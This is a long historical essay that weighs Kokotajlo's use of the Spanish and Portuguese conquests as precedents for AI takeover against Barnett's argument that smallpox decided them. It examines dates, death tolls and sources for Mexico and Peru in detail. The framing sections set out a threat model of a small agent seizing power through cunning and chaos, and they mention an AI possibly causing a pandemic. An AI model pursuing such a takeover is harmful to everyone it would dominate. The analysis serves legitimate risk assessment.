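# Did smallpox win the conquistadors' wars? The epidemic objection to Kokotajlo's precedents for AI takeover, and his replies

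## Kokotajlo's argument and the objection from disease

In the first half of the sixteenth century, small Spanish forces led by Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest states in the Americas. Small Portuguese forces led by Afonso de Albuquerque seized many of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean. The wars in the Americas coincided with epidemics of smallpox and other Old World diseases, which killed a large part of the population. Historians disagree about how much weapons, native allies, leadership and disease each contributed to the Spanish victories. In 2020 some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence took up the same question, because one of them, Kokotajlo, had used the conquests as evidence about how a small but capable agent might seize power.

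### Three conquests as precedents

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) is a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. It was published on 29 February 2020 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He was responding to a view he had heard from colleagues, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and which he disagreed with. As he summarised it, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined, so an aspiring conqueror must either start out as something like a major nation-state or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI that begins in one laboratory with little money is unlikely to meet the first condition, and people who held this view thought the second unlikely too.

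Kokotajlo answered with three cases.

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, meaning to conquer an empire of several million people. Two years later he took its island capital, Tenochtitlan, on the site of today's Mexico City. By then he led about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor Atahualpa and took him hostage. The Spaniards governed through him and then through puppet rulers. They fought off a series of revolts, fought among themselves, and by 1572 held the whole region.

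Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he fought states far richer and more populous than Portugal. Some of them had more cannon than he did. In 1506 he and the Portuguese king drew up a plan to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut rivals out of its trade, and by 1513 he had carried it out.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' victories partly to technology, but he thinks this advantage was far from overwhelming, because Aztecs could and did kill men in armour and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. His guess, which he calls non-expert, is that they would have lacked the conquistadors' strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributes to experience.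 The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The conquistadors' opponents had never dealt with anything similar.

Kokotajlo also answers the charge that he picked convenient cases. He argues that three brilliant conquerors from the same part of Europe within thirty years suggest a common cause, whereas one might be a fluke. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, and found him by guessing that someone like him should have existed.

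From all this he concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite:

- holding a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power;
- having technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', but not that much better;
- knowing very little about the place when the conquest begins;
- being disunited (Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves).

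Kokotajlo thinks the precedent argument makes an AI takeover without miraculous technology less implausible than many people suppose. He adds that he is not a historian and that case studies prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo argues by counterexample, so he needs very few cases. If even one weak party took over a strong one, a conqueror does not have to be more powerful than everyone else. But a case counts only if the strong party was still strong at the time. The conquest of an empire that something else had already broken would show little about what cunning and steel weapons can achieve.

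### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, made the epidemic objection on 7 March 2020. He argued that Old World disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas, and that Spanish technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them.

Its biology is simple. Europeans had lived for centuries with smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and plague, and most adults had acquired immunity to the common ones by surviving them. Americans had met none of these diseases. The exchange ran almost entirely in one direction because, on the account Barnett took from the geographer Jared Diamond, such infections had passed to humans from livestock, and American societies kept few domesticated animals. Syphilis was about the only thing that went back the other way. (Later genetic work has weakened the livestock story, which now looks likely for measles, possible for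 influenza and doubtful for most of the rest. The military question does not turn on it: what matters there is who had immunity in 1520, however they came by it.)

Barnett pointed out that an epidemic reached Peru before the Spaniards did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac, his chosen heir and much of the court, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. For Mexico, Barnett cited descriptions of an Aztec army weakened by smallpox and a chain of command that had collapsed. To isolate the effect of disease, he compared the Americas with Africa. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Africans shared the Old World immunities that Native Americans lacked.

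Kokotajlo wrote that the diseases were already endemic when both Cortés and Pizarro arrived. This is wrong as stated, because smallpox reached Mexico only in 1520, the year after Cortés landed. Kokotajlo gave three replies to the objection from disease. The timing reply, which relies partly on this delay, is that Cortés had gained much before disease struck and Pizarro came after the worst had passed. The numbers reply is that even a 90% loss of population left the defenders vastly more numerous than the Spaniards. The Portuguese reply is that Afonso won with no help from an epidemic.

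Barnett also estimated that the Inca conquest was about 80% due to disease. This figure is hard to interpret as a share of credit. Such shares make sense when causes add up, as when two people carry bricks to the same pile, but the effects of an epidemic and a cavalry charge are more like numbers multiplied together, so removing either may remove most of the result. The figure is clearer as a statement about chances. If, for illustration, a Spanish commander had a 60% chance of winning with the epidemic and a 12% chance without it, the epidemic would account for 48 of the 60 percentage points, or 80%.

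Put this way, the two men disagree less than they seemed to. In May 2020, partway through his reading, Kokotajlo posted *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?*, a set of forecasts about what he would find. He was 80% confident he would eventually conclude that Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without the disease. In the invented example, that prediction comes true and the epidemic's share is still 80%. Barnett's figure was for Peru and Kokotajlo's for Mexico, but the arithmetic is the same for either country. A one-in-eight chance of taking an empire with 500 men would still be remarkable, and would be most of what the precedent argument requires.

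### What Crosby, Diamond and Mann claim

Barnett presented his thesis as the consensus of historians and named three authors: Alfred Crosby, Jared Diamond and Charles Mann. All three give disease great weight, but none of them quite says that technology and strategy mattered little.

The modern argument starts with Crosby's 1967 article "Conquistador y Pestilencia", which followed smallpox from the Caribbean to Mexico and, probably, on to the Andes, and linked the pandemic to the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires. A version of it became a chapter of *The Columbian Exchange* (1972), his book on the plants, animals and germs that crossed the Atlantic after 1492. Crosby lists steel, firearms, horses and the disunity of the Indians, and reckons each was worth hundreds of soldiers to Cortés and Pizarro. He then adds disease, an advantage he thought historians had underrated. He also drew the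 contrast with Africa.

In 1976 Crosby popularized the term virgin-soil epidemic for an outbreak in a population with no earlier exposure to the disease. In Europe smallpox was largely an illness of children, because most adults had already had it. In a virgin-soil epidemic it strikes adults as well, so farmers, nurses and soldiers fall ill together, and people who might have survived the infection die of hunger and neglect. This matters for the epidemic objection because it explains how a disease could cripple an army or a government more than its death toll alone would suggest.

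Later writers often reduced the idea to the claim that Indians had "no immunity". The historian David S. Jones objects to this in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). As Jones reads him, Crosby played down inherited weakness and stressed the lack of childhood exposure, malnutrition, and the social chaos that colonisation produced. This last factor is a problem for Barnett, who treats disease as an outside force that devastated the empires and let the Spaniards conquer them. To the extent that war, siege and forced labour raised the death rate, some of the deaths resulted from the conquest and so cannot explain it.

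Diamond, the author Barnett relies on most, gives no single ranking of the causes. Chapter 3 of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), on the capture of Atahualpa, lists military technology (steel, guns and horses), infectious disease, ships, centralised government and writing among the immediate reasons for Pizarro's success. Diamond stresses equipment when he discusses the fighting itself. In a passage from the same book, which PBS reprinted as *The Conquest of the Incas*, he says Pizarro had only a dozen guns, which were hard to load and fire, and that steel swords, lances and daggers mattered far more because they cut through quilted armour, while Inca clubs rarely killed a Spaniard. In a lecture, *Jared Diamond Talk*, he names swords, guns and horses first among the proximate reasons and says they repeatedly let a few dozen horsemen beat armies of thousands.

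In chapter 11, Diamond instead emphasizes disease. He observes that far more Native Americans died of germs than in battle, and he calls smallpox the decisive advantage in Cortés's second campaign, which took Tenochtitlan. He credits the earlier march to the capital, and the escape from it, to Spanish arms and Aztec inexperience. He holds that without the epidemic, Pizarro would have faced a united empire in Peru. Across the two chapters, Diamond gives germs a large part in weakening and dividing the empires, and credits steel and horses with winning the battles. Barnett can fairly cite him for the claim that disease was decisive in Mexico, but not for the claim that technology hardly mattered.

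This does little to help Kokotajlo's argument. If a few dozen riders could rout thousands, the Spanish had an enormous advantage in battle, which makes the conquests weaker evidence that a modest advantage is enough. His argument from precedent can therefore fail if steel weapons contributed too much to the Spanish victories, as well as if disease did.

Mann's *1493* (2011) is mostly about what happened after the conquests, as crops, silver, people and microbes moved around the world. Mann describes smallpox entering Hispaniola in 1518 and spreading to Mexico and Peru, and estimates that new diseases killed three-quarters or more of the hemisphere's people over the next two centuries. That estimate is about how the Americas lost their population, not how Cortés took Tenochtitlan in 1521.

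Popular accounts often treat Europe's military success and the collapse of the native population together. PBS's *The Story Of... Smallpox*, a companion page to the television series based on Diamond's book, gives weapons, writing and horses much of the credit for the military success and uses germs to explain why so many people then disappeared. The deaths behind the disease thesis also accumulated over a long time. The Gresham College lecture *The Pathology of Discovery and Conquest* describes the population of the Americas falling from between 50 and 60 million in 1492 to about 6 million a century and a half later, through a succession of epidemics that might each kill 20 or 30 per cent or more. A loss of 90% explains why Spain could keep Mexico and Peru for three hundred years. Cortés and Pizarro fought their first campaigns in the opening stage of that decline, when losses were severe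 but had not yet reached 90%.

Some historians do hold the thesis in the strong form that Barnett wanted. Noble David Cook (1998) argues in *Born to die* that disease, not military force, gave a handful of Europeans the New World. Barnett therefore had a serious scholarly position behind him, though "consensus" was too strong a word for it.

### Two conclusions that sound alike

After Kokotajlo replied, Barnett distinguished two readings of the post. He agreed completely that small groups with little military or strategic advantage can still take over large areas, since the conquests happened. But he denied that small advantages are often sufficient by themselves, and he worried that readers would come away believing they are.

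The disagreement is over the words "by themselves". A lit match can burn down a forest, but how dangerous matches are depends on how often the forest is dry. Barnett thought the epidemic was what made America "dry", and that it was a rare and extreme event. If he was right, anyone who wants to learn about AI from the conquests should study whether an AI could cause a pandemic rather than study Spanish diplomacy.

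Kokotajlo's summary says only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", which is close to the claim Barnett accepts. But his explanation of them, and his advice to picture an AI about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was, depend on the claim Barnett rejects. In reply, Kokotajlo retreated to a middle position, that the conquerors may have needed disorder but that ordinary civil wars and rebellions often cause it without any plague. Barnett answered that this made the thesis trivial, since it is well known that a well-organised group can seize a society already in disarray, and that it left open whether AI would arrive in such a society. Kokotajlo admitted that he was close to being persuaded that the thesis was trivial.

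### The caveat and its withdrawal

Kokotajlo added a note below the post's summary saying that his conclusion probably needed a qualification, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", and credited Barnett and another reader, Lucy.ea8, for the pushback. He said he would concede if histories of the conquests showed that disarray from disease had made local people receptive to the Spaniards when they would otherwise have sent them away. He expected to find instead that local people had joined Cortés out of hatred for Tenochtitlan and interest in a powerful stranger.

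Kokotajlo then read more history, and by late June 2020 he was telling an online audience that he knew much more about the conquests and that his overall opinion had not changed. In a second edit to the post, he retracted the first edit, citing "three giant history books", and declared his original claims correct. In December 2021 he endorsed the post again in a review for LessWrong, the forum that had republished it, and wrote that the critique from disease "seems to have been pretty wrong".

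Kokotajlo didn't need to go that far. The caveat was about chaos, not smallpox, and nobody in the dispute doubts that Pizarro arrived during a civil war. Kokotajlo says so in his own summary of the Peruvian case. The caveat accurately described how the Spaniards won in Peru, and the limits of disease in Mexico give no reason to drop it, though he could reasonably hold that the Spaniards might have won without any disruption.

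People still refer to the argument. The LessWrong copy of *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* lists later posts that link to it, including an essay from March 2026 and the April 2025 announcement of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Kokotajlo has also recommended *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman 2025), a long narrative of the Peruvian war by the blogger Matt Lakeman. Lakeman counts about 180 Spaniards at the start and later more than 1,000, though rarely over 500 in one place, against an empire of perhaps 10 million. He credits the Spaniards' success to extraordinary leadership, which turned a technological imbalance into a far larger military and diplomatic one. His explanation has the same two parts as Kokotajlo's, but it gives somewhat more weight to technology, since he describes an "imbalance" where Kokotajlo describes Spanish technology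 as "not that much better".

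## Mexico, 1519 to 1521: conquest before and after smallpox

Whether the timing reply works for Mexico depends on what Cortés had won before smallpox arrived and what he still had to win afterwards. Historians agree on most of the dates. Indigenous Mexico's *Smallpox Comes to the Americas (1507-1524)* covers the outbreak in the Caribbean and the Spanish landing. Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995) covers the disease's spread through central Mexico from April 1520 to January 1521. The table combines their dates with the standard ones for the war.

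| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1518 | Smallpox breaks out in the mines of Hispaniola and later spreads to Cuba |
| 22 April 1519 | Cortés's fleet anchors off the Gulf coast, near today's Veracruz |
| September 1519 | After several battles, Tlaxcala makes peace with Cortés and becomes his ally |
| November 1519 | Cortés enters Tenochtitlan and, by his own account, soon takes the emperor Moctezuma hostage |
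| April 1520 | Pánfilo de Narváez arrives from Cuba with a larger force to arrest Cortés, bringing smallpox |
| May 1520 | Cortés defeats Narváez and absorbs his men; in the capital, the Spaniards he left behind massacre nobles at a festival and the city rises |
| 30 June 1520 | The Spaniards flee Tenochtitlan by night with heavy losses; Moctezuma is already dead |
| September or October 1520 | Smallpox reaches Tenochtitlan, where it lasts about sixty days |
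| Late November or early December 1520 | The new emperor, Cuitláhuac, dies of smallpox |
| January 1521 | Cortés is back in the Valley of Mexico, preparing his attack |
| Late May 1521 | The siege of Tenochtitlan begins |
| 13 August 1521 | The Spaniards capture the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, and the city falls |

Kokotajlo's summary, based on Wikipedia articles, has the sequence broadly right, though some details are off. He says Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519, but according to an account from the University of Texas at Austin (2024), Cortés stopped in Yucatán first and then sailed on to get as near the capital as he could. Kokotajlo also dates the "final assault" to May 1521, but that is when the siege began, and the city held out until August.

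Kokotajlo makes one important mistake, about Tlaxcala. He describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and says Cortés allied with it only after fleeing the capital. But Tlaxcala had never been part of the empire. *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Matt Gardiner in an undergraduate history journal, describes repeated Aztec attempts to conquer it, with thousands of casualties in battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517. Its leaders sided with Cortés in 1519, before he first saw Tenochtitlan. The mistake weakens Kokotajlo's own case, because it places the most important alliance of the war just before the epidemic instead of a year earlier.

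### What Cortés had won before the epidemic

Kokotajlo first gave the timing reply in March 2020, when a reader of the post asked about disease. He answered that Cortés had got "pretty far" before it became an issue. Another reader, citing Mann's *1493*, objected that disease had weakened Mexico before Cortés arrived. Kokotajlo read the book and found one sentence supporting this, and a fuller passage near the end that put the epidemic after the flight from the capital. He was right to trust the second passage. McCaa notes that historians on both sides of the argument about the epidemic's severity agree that smallpox first reached central Mexico in April or May 1520.

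By then Cortés had fought his way inland, won over Tlaxcala and installed himself in the Aztec capital, all without help from disease. The timing reply also covers July 1520, when Cortés had been defeated and his army wrecked, and the Aztecs were trying to unite the native states against him. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his force, but one of their rulers, Maxixcatzin, argued for standing by the Spaniards and persuaded the others. Smallpox was spreading inland that summer, but nothing in McCaa's account suggests that it influenced the decision. Maxixcatzin died of it only after he had secured his people's loyalty to the Spaniards.

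The claim that Cortés had already conquered the Aztecs is weaker. After more reading, Kokotajlo wrote that Cortés had "actually ruled all Mexico for several months" before the disease arrived. The evidence for this comes largely from Cortés's letters to the emperor Charles V, which McCaa describes as briefs written to advance his cause. Cortés had disobeyed his orders and needed to show that he had gained an empire for the crown. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma went on governing his city for most of this period. If so, Cortés had only a strong alliance and a precarious position as a guest before the epidemic.

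The dates also support Barnett's argument. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached the city, and he captured it only afterwards. Someone who knew nothing else about the war would guess that he won because of the disease.

But Cortés had also received more men and supplies in the meantime, and his shipbuilder had overseen the construction of thirteen brigantines for use on the lake. Gardiner explains that Tenochtitlan depended on imported food and the lake around it was too salty to drink, so an enemy who controlled the water and the causeways could starve the city. Kokotajlo came to think the brigantines were extremely important and perhaps necessary. A blockade would have worked against a healthy city too, and with more people to feed, the city would have run out of food sooner.

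The Narváez expedition makes it even harder to isolate the effect of disease. Its fleet brought both smallpox and several hundred soldiers whom Cortés recruited, and its arrival drew him away from the capital just before the massacre. A fair test of the epidemic objection is therefore what would have happened if the fleet had brought the soldiers without the virus. This scenario is plausible, since Cortés's own fleet left Cuba early in 1519, after smallpox had broken out on neighbouring Hispaniola, and did not bring it to the mainland.

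### How many people died in 1520

In 1993 the historian Francis Brooks argued that the first epidemic in central Mexico was "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". If he was right, the epidemic objection fails for Mexico no matter when the epidemic struck. Brooks worked from five sixteenth-century accounts and argued that the stories of mass death went back to one of them, a history attributed to the Franciscan friar Motolinía. He thought its author had shaped the account to match the ten plagues of Egypt.

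McCaa began with some sympathy for this view but ended by rejecting it. He found a witness independent of Motolinía, the Spanish judge Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, who sailed with Narváez and reported in August 1520 that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland. McCaa also showed that Brooks had relied on a corrupt abridgement of Motolinía's work. The fuller version says that half the people died in some provinces and rather fewer in others, which the abridger changed to more than half in most provinces.

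Native records also support this. One set of annals in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, lists only two epidemics in the century before the Spaniards came, but records that two rulers died of smallpox in 1520. The annals of Tecamachalco give smallpox as the event of that year and do not mention the war.

McCaa also makes a simple calculation from the fact that smallpox was a childhood disease in Spain. If children made up a third of the Mexican population, an outbreak that hit all ages would have a death rate about three times the European one, even before counting those who died because nobody was well enough to bring them water or make bread. He concludes that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range, or about 30%.

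McCaa has the much stronger argument, but his range is wide and later work has narrowed it little. *Demographic catastrophe and its causes*, a later University of Minnesota outline, still treats it as a puzzle why smallpox was so much more virulent in the Americas than in Europe. The archaeologist Rebecca Storey reports recent population estimates for Mesoamerica of 16 to nearly 30 million, and asks how far anyone should trust the conquistadors' counts of the armies they faced. Those doubts also apply to the figures in Kokotajlo's summary, such as the 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the siege.

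### Three complaints about *1493*

In April 2020, after finishing *1493*, Kokotajlo wrote that Mann exaggerated the role of smallpox, and gave three reasons.

His first complaint was that Mann compares two unlike events. By Kokotajlo's account, Mann contrasts a first assault on Tenochtitlan, which failed because the city was too strong, with a second that succeeded because disease had weakened it. But the "first assault" was an escape by Cortés and his men from a palace where they were besieged. The second was a planned campaign with ships, cannon and an enormous native army.

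This is correct, and it undermines Mann's comparison. But it doesn't show that Cortés could have taken a healthy Tenochtitlan, because he never tried. The escape is some evidence of the resistance he would have met. Kokotajlo says Cortés had "his few hundred followers", but by Kokotajlo's own summary, Cortés had just absorbed the survivors of a force twice the size of his own. He had well over a thousand Spaniards in the city, along with Tlaxcalan auxiliaries, and the Aztecs nearly annihilated them.

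Kokotajlo's second complaint was that smallpox struck Cortés's allies too. McCaa's sources support this. The disease spread through Tlaxcala before it reached the capital, and it killed Maxixcatzin and lords of Chalco.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 Spaniards have 100,000 native allies and face 100,000 native enemies, and that smallpox kills 40% of the natives on each side and no Spaniards. Cortés now has 60,000 allies against 60,000 enemies, so the native balance is unchanged. The Spaniards' share of their own coalition rises from about 1.0% to 1.6%, and the number of enemies per Spaniard falls from 100 to 60. The Spaniards are better placed both against the enemy and within the alliance, but they are still a tiny minority of their own army. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk and discussion from June 2020, Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's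 army at 98%.

The example assumes equal losses, and nobody knows whether they were equal. If the allies lost 30% and the enemy 40%, Cortés would have 70,000 men against 60,000. Nursing could have caused such a gap. Spaniards knew from home that people with smallpox often recover if someone keeps them warm and gives them food and water. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899, in which about 6% of those who accepted nursing died, against 74% in a settlement that refused it. He doesn't know whether Cortés's men nursed their allies, but they certainly didn't nurse the people of Tenochtitlan.

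The timing of the illness also mattered. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in Cortés's army, recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed in early 1521 partly because many of its warriors were still too weak from smallpox to fight. Texcoco was one of the empire's three leading cities, and Cortés made it his base for the siege. Aztec elders who lived through the war also remembered that the epidemic greatly weakened their warriors.

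The third complaint was that the last battle was hard fought. Cortés, Kokotajlo wrote, "didn't exactly walk in over the corpses of smallpox-ridden defenders". That is true. The siege lasted eleven weeks, and about a month in, the Aztecs ambushed one of the Spanish columns and captured dozens of Spaniards. The epidemic in the city had ended about five months before the siege began.

I would be a mistake to count this as evidence that smallpox mattered little.

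If Cortés had won easily, he could probably have managed without the epidemic, but in a close contest any one advantage may have decided the result. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought in the siege, thought the epidemic had. In the 1540s he testified that smallpox and measles had killed more than a quarter of the Indians, including many warriors and captains the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight, and that this had hastened the end of the war. He was then petitioning the crown for a reward, so he had some reason to play down anything that made the victory look easier.

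### Dead rulers and their successors

Smallpox also killed Cuitláhuac, who had driven the Spaniards out. Brooks denied that any source gives smallpox as the cause of his death, but McCaa finds it named as the cause in several native annals and in a history that Peter Martyr wrote in Spain by 1526. Cuitláhuac died after ruling for eighty days, about a month before Cortés renewed the war.

A new Aztec emperor normally confirmed his authority by raiding subject towns. Cuauhtémoc, Cuitláhuac's young successor, had no time to do this, and Cortés won over many of those towns one by one, often by negotiation. Kokotajlo thinks the new emperor was seemingly just as competent as the old one. He may be right, but competence didn't give Cuauhtémoc the time he needed. But a military history that McCaa quotes attributes the collapse of Aztec alliances to the deaths of two kings, and smallpox killed only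 one of them, Cuitláhuac. Moctezuma died in Spanish custody, killed by the Spaniards or by stones his own people threw, depending on the account.

Smallpox helped Cortés more directly among his allies, where he chose successors to chiefs who had died. He told Charles V in May 1522 that many chiefs had been dying of smallpox and that their people wanted him to name the replacements. Díaz, who was in Tlaxcala while Cortés was making such appointments, also describes these successions in an account that appears in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*. Cortés had a motive to stress the requests, because he was excusing his use of a royal power. Still, the appointments are well attested, and they count against Kokotajlo's claim that people treated Cortés much the same before and after the disease. The epidemic created the vacancies, and Cortés could fill them because he was already a leading figure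 in the alliance. He had no such influence in Tenochtitlan, where the Aztecs chose Cuauhtémoc themselves.

### Kokotajlo's predictions and his reading

The forecasts that Kokotajlo posted in May 2020 included several about Cortés. He later scored them himself.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though his book gave no numbers |
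| Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| He would find evidence of disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew more than the Aztecs about earlier contacts between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than he had expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish arms and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
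| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |

Writing the predictions down in advance was good practice, but some of them were weak tests. The first would have come true even if smallpox had killed nine enemies for every ally. The third might have come true if he had read McCaa, since Cortés's appointment of native rulers is close to what he was looking for. The last verdict is a problem for the precedent argument, where superior cunning is supposed to explain what technology can't.

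He wrote that Cortés's chance of winning without disease was "Maybe not >50%, but definitely >10% and possibly >50%." He reasoned that the uprising might never have happened if the Spaniards had not massacred the nobles, or that Cortés might have put it down anyway. This estimate covers Cortés's prospects when he landed, which are the ones that matter for a precedent. By July 1520 the uprising had happened, and he could win only by coming back and taking the city. His chance of doing that without smallpox may have been a good deal lower.

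Kokotajlo scored the predictions using William Prescott's classic history of the two conquests. He dated it to the 1830s, but Prescott published the Mexican part in 1843 and the Peruvian part in 1847. That was more than a century before Crosby made disease a central question, so Prescott had less reason to ask how much it had contributed. Some of the evidence was also not yet in print, such as Vázquez de Ayllón's report, which first appeared in 1866. Anyone who relies on Cortés will tend to underrate smallpox, because he gave it about half a page in some 250 pages of letters. Kokotajlo later cited "three giant history books" without naming them in his note. *1493*, the modern book he is known to have read on the question, disagreed with him.

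Kokotajlo's estimate supports the conclusion of his original post, which requires only a modest chance of victory without smallpox. It gives much less support to his statement that disease had "fairly little" to do with the victory. He defined "fairly little" as not enough to undermine his conclusions, and he can defend the statement in that sense. But most readers will take it to mean that smallpox made little difference to the outcome, and his estimate is consistent with smallpox having made Cortés several times as likely to win.

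## Peru: an epidemic and a civil war before Pizarro

Smallpox reached Mexico in the middle of the war, but in Peru, as Barnett pointed out, an epidemic came before the war with the Spanish. It killed Huayna Capac in the mid-1520s, while he was campaigning in the far north of his empire, and then killed his chosen heir, Ninan Cuyochi. Two other sons fought over the succession for about four years. Huáscar held Cusco, the capital, while Atahualpa held the north and had most of the veteran army. When Pizarro marched inland in 1532, Atahualpa was about to win the civil war.

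Atahualpa was camped outside the town of Cajamarca with between 30,000 and 80,000 men, and he invited Pizarro's men to visit. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* recounts that the 168 Spaniards ambushed him in the town square on 16 November 1532 and massacred his guards. They collected an enormous ransom for him, killed him anyway in July 1533, and took Cusco later that year. Manco Inca, another of Huayna Capac's sons, became their puppet emperor.

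In 1536 Manco turned on the Spanish and besieged Cusco for about ten months. He failed to take it and withdrew to remote Vilcabamba, where he and his sons kept an Inca state alive until 1572. In History Hit's *Inca Apocalypse*, a podcast about his book of the same name, the archaeologist R. Alan Covey rejects the usual story of a rapid and decisive conquest. Bowdoin College's *The Decline of a Civilization* (2022) reports a similar argument from a scholar named Elmore, who points to decades of native rebellion and of civil war among the conquistadors. Kokotajlo replies that, for his purposes, a people is conquered once it has no realistic chance of driving the invaders out, however long the rest of the conquest takes. In Peru that probably happened when Manco's siege failed in 1537, so the conquest still took five years.

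### What killed Huayna Capac

The Incas kept records on knotted cords called quipus and had no writing, so every written account of the emperor's death dates from after the conquest. *El impacto de las enfermedades en el mundo andino del siglo XVI* (Cook 1999) compares the main accounts.

| Account | Written | Cause of death |
|---|---|---|
| Quipu keepers, questioned by the Spanish governor | early 1540s | Smallpox |
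| Juan de Betanzos, a soldier married to an Inca princess | early 1550s | An illness with "scabies and leprosy" that took away his reason and killed him in four days |
| Pedro de Cieza de León, a soldier | early 1550s | Smallpox |
| Pedro Pizarro, who served in the conquest | about 1571 | Smallpox, new to the country |
| Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, official historian | early 1570s | Fever, though others said smallpox and measles |
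| Miguel Cabello de Balboa, a priest | about 1586 | Fever |
| Garcilaso de la Vega, son of a Spaniard and an Inca noblewoman | early 1600s | A chill and fever after bathing in a lake |

Cook concludes that the disease was probably smallpox. He thinks Betanzos was translating Quechua names for skin diseases that looked similar, and that Garcilaso may have found smallpox too ugly a death for a glorious king.

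Robert McCaa, who defended the severity of the Mexican epidemic against Brooks, is much more doubtful about Peru. In *Why Blame Smallpox?* (2013), McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez call the documentary evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". It consists mostly of brief references in chronicles, few of which explicitly attribute Huayna Capac's death to smallpox. The chroniclers also copied from one another, so the seven accounts are not all independent. Cook finds Sarmiento and Cabello so similar that he suspects heavy borrowing.

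Betanzos's four days are too short for a typical case of smallpox, which usually kills in the second week. A rarer, haemorrhagic form kills faster and produces a rash like that of measles, which might explain why some chroniclers mention both diseases. Kiracofe and Marr (2003) propose bartonellosis instead, a bacterial infection native to the Andes and carried by sandflies. It causes fever and, later, warty growths on the skin. Few historians agree with them, but if they are right, Barnett can no longer cite Peru as a case of Old World disease, and the emperor's death becomes the sort of local misfortune that Kokotajlo says can befall any empire.

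Genetic evidence does not show whether smallpox reached the Andes before Pizarro. In 2026 the geneticist Shigeki Nakagome and his colleagues published smallpox DNA from two of thirteen sets of human remains from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile. According to *Telltale DNA*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the strain had split from a European branch of the virus around 1296. So smallpox did reach the Andes from Europe. But Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* dates the burials to between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so the two people could have died before or after Pizarro arrived.

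An earlier study found bone damage typical of smallpox in two small children from a cemetery on the north coast of Peru that was in use around 1540. According to Live Science's *Skeletons of Incan kids buried 500 years ago found marred with smallpox*, the study concluded that the disease probably arrived in the area with Pizarro's men, which is hard to reconcile with a great smallpox epidemic in the 1520s.

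The route is also unknown, but the disease most likely came overland or by sea from Panama, where Spaniards had lived since 1514. Cook points out that native rafts on the Pacific coast could carry twenty people or more over long distances. But Sarmiento and Cabello both say the pestilence killed the emperor's relatives in Cusco while he was still healthy in the north. This led the historian Woodrow Borah to suggest that it came from the south, brought by Magellan's expedition when it stopped at the Río de la Plata in 1520.

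Sarmiento dates the emperor Huayna Capac's death to Christmas 1524, while Lakeman places it in 1528, weeks after Pizarro's first visit to Tumbes. Pizarro's men found that northern port rich and well built. If the epidemic had passed through by 1525, Tumbes had either escaped lightly or recovered within three years. On Lakeman's dating, the Spaniards saw the city before the disease did its worst. When they returned, it lay in ruins, and the survivor they questioned blamed Atahualpa's troops.

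### How many died before 1532

Cieza wrote that more than 200,000 people died, and Lakeman repeats the figure. That is 2% of an empire of 10 million. Cook puts the toll at 30% to 50% of the Andean population and thinks it made Pizarro's victory relatively easy. Barnett used a higher estimate from Wikipedia, that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years.

None of these numbers comes from a census. Covey told CIDRAP that Spanish counts from the 1570s show the population falling by about half in some thirty years, but that decline happened in the colonial period, and he attributes part of it to forced labour, hunger and violence. Khrystyne Tschinkel, who studied the two children, thinks it odd that archaeologists have not found the dead: "Where are they? What happened to them?" The lack of graves is weak evidence, because archaeologists have searched only a little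 of the Andes, but it does not support the highest estimates.

Cook also raises the possibility of a second epidemic just before Cajamarca. In May 1531 an official in Panama wrote to Charles V that a pestilence from a Nicaraguan ship had killed two-thirds of the people there, some within hours. Cook thinks a similar epidemic may have reached the southern highlands of Peru that year. If it did, that would undermine the timing reply, because Pizarro would have marched into a country that was still sick.

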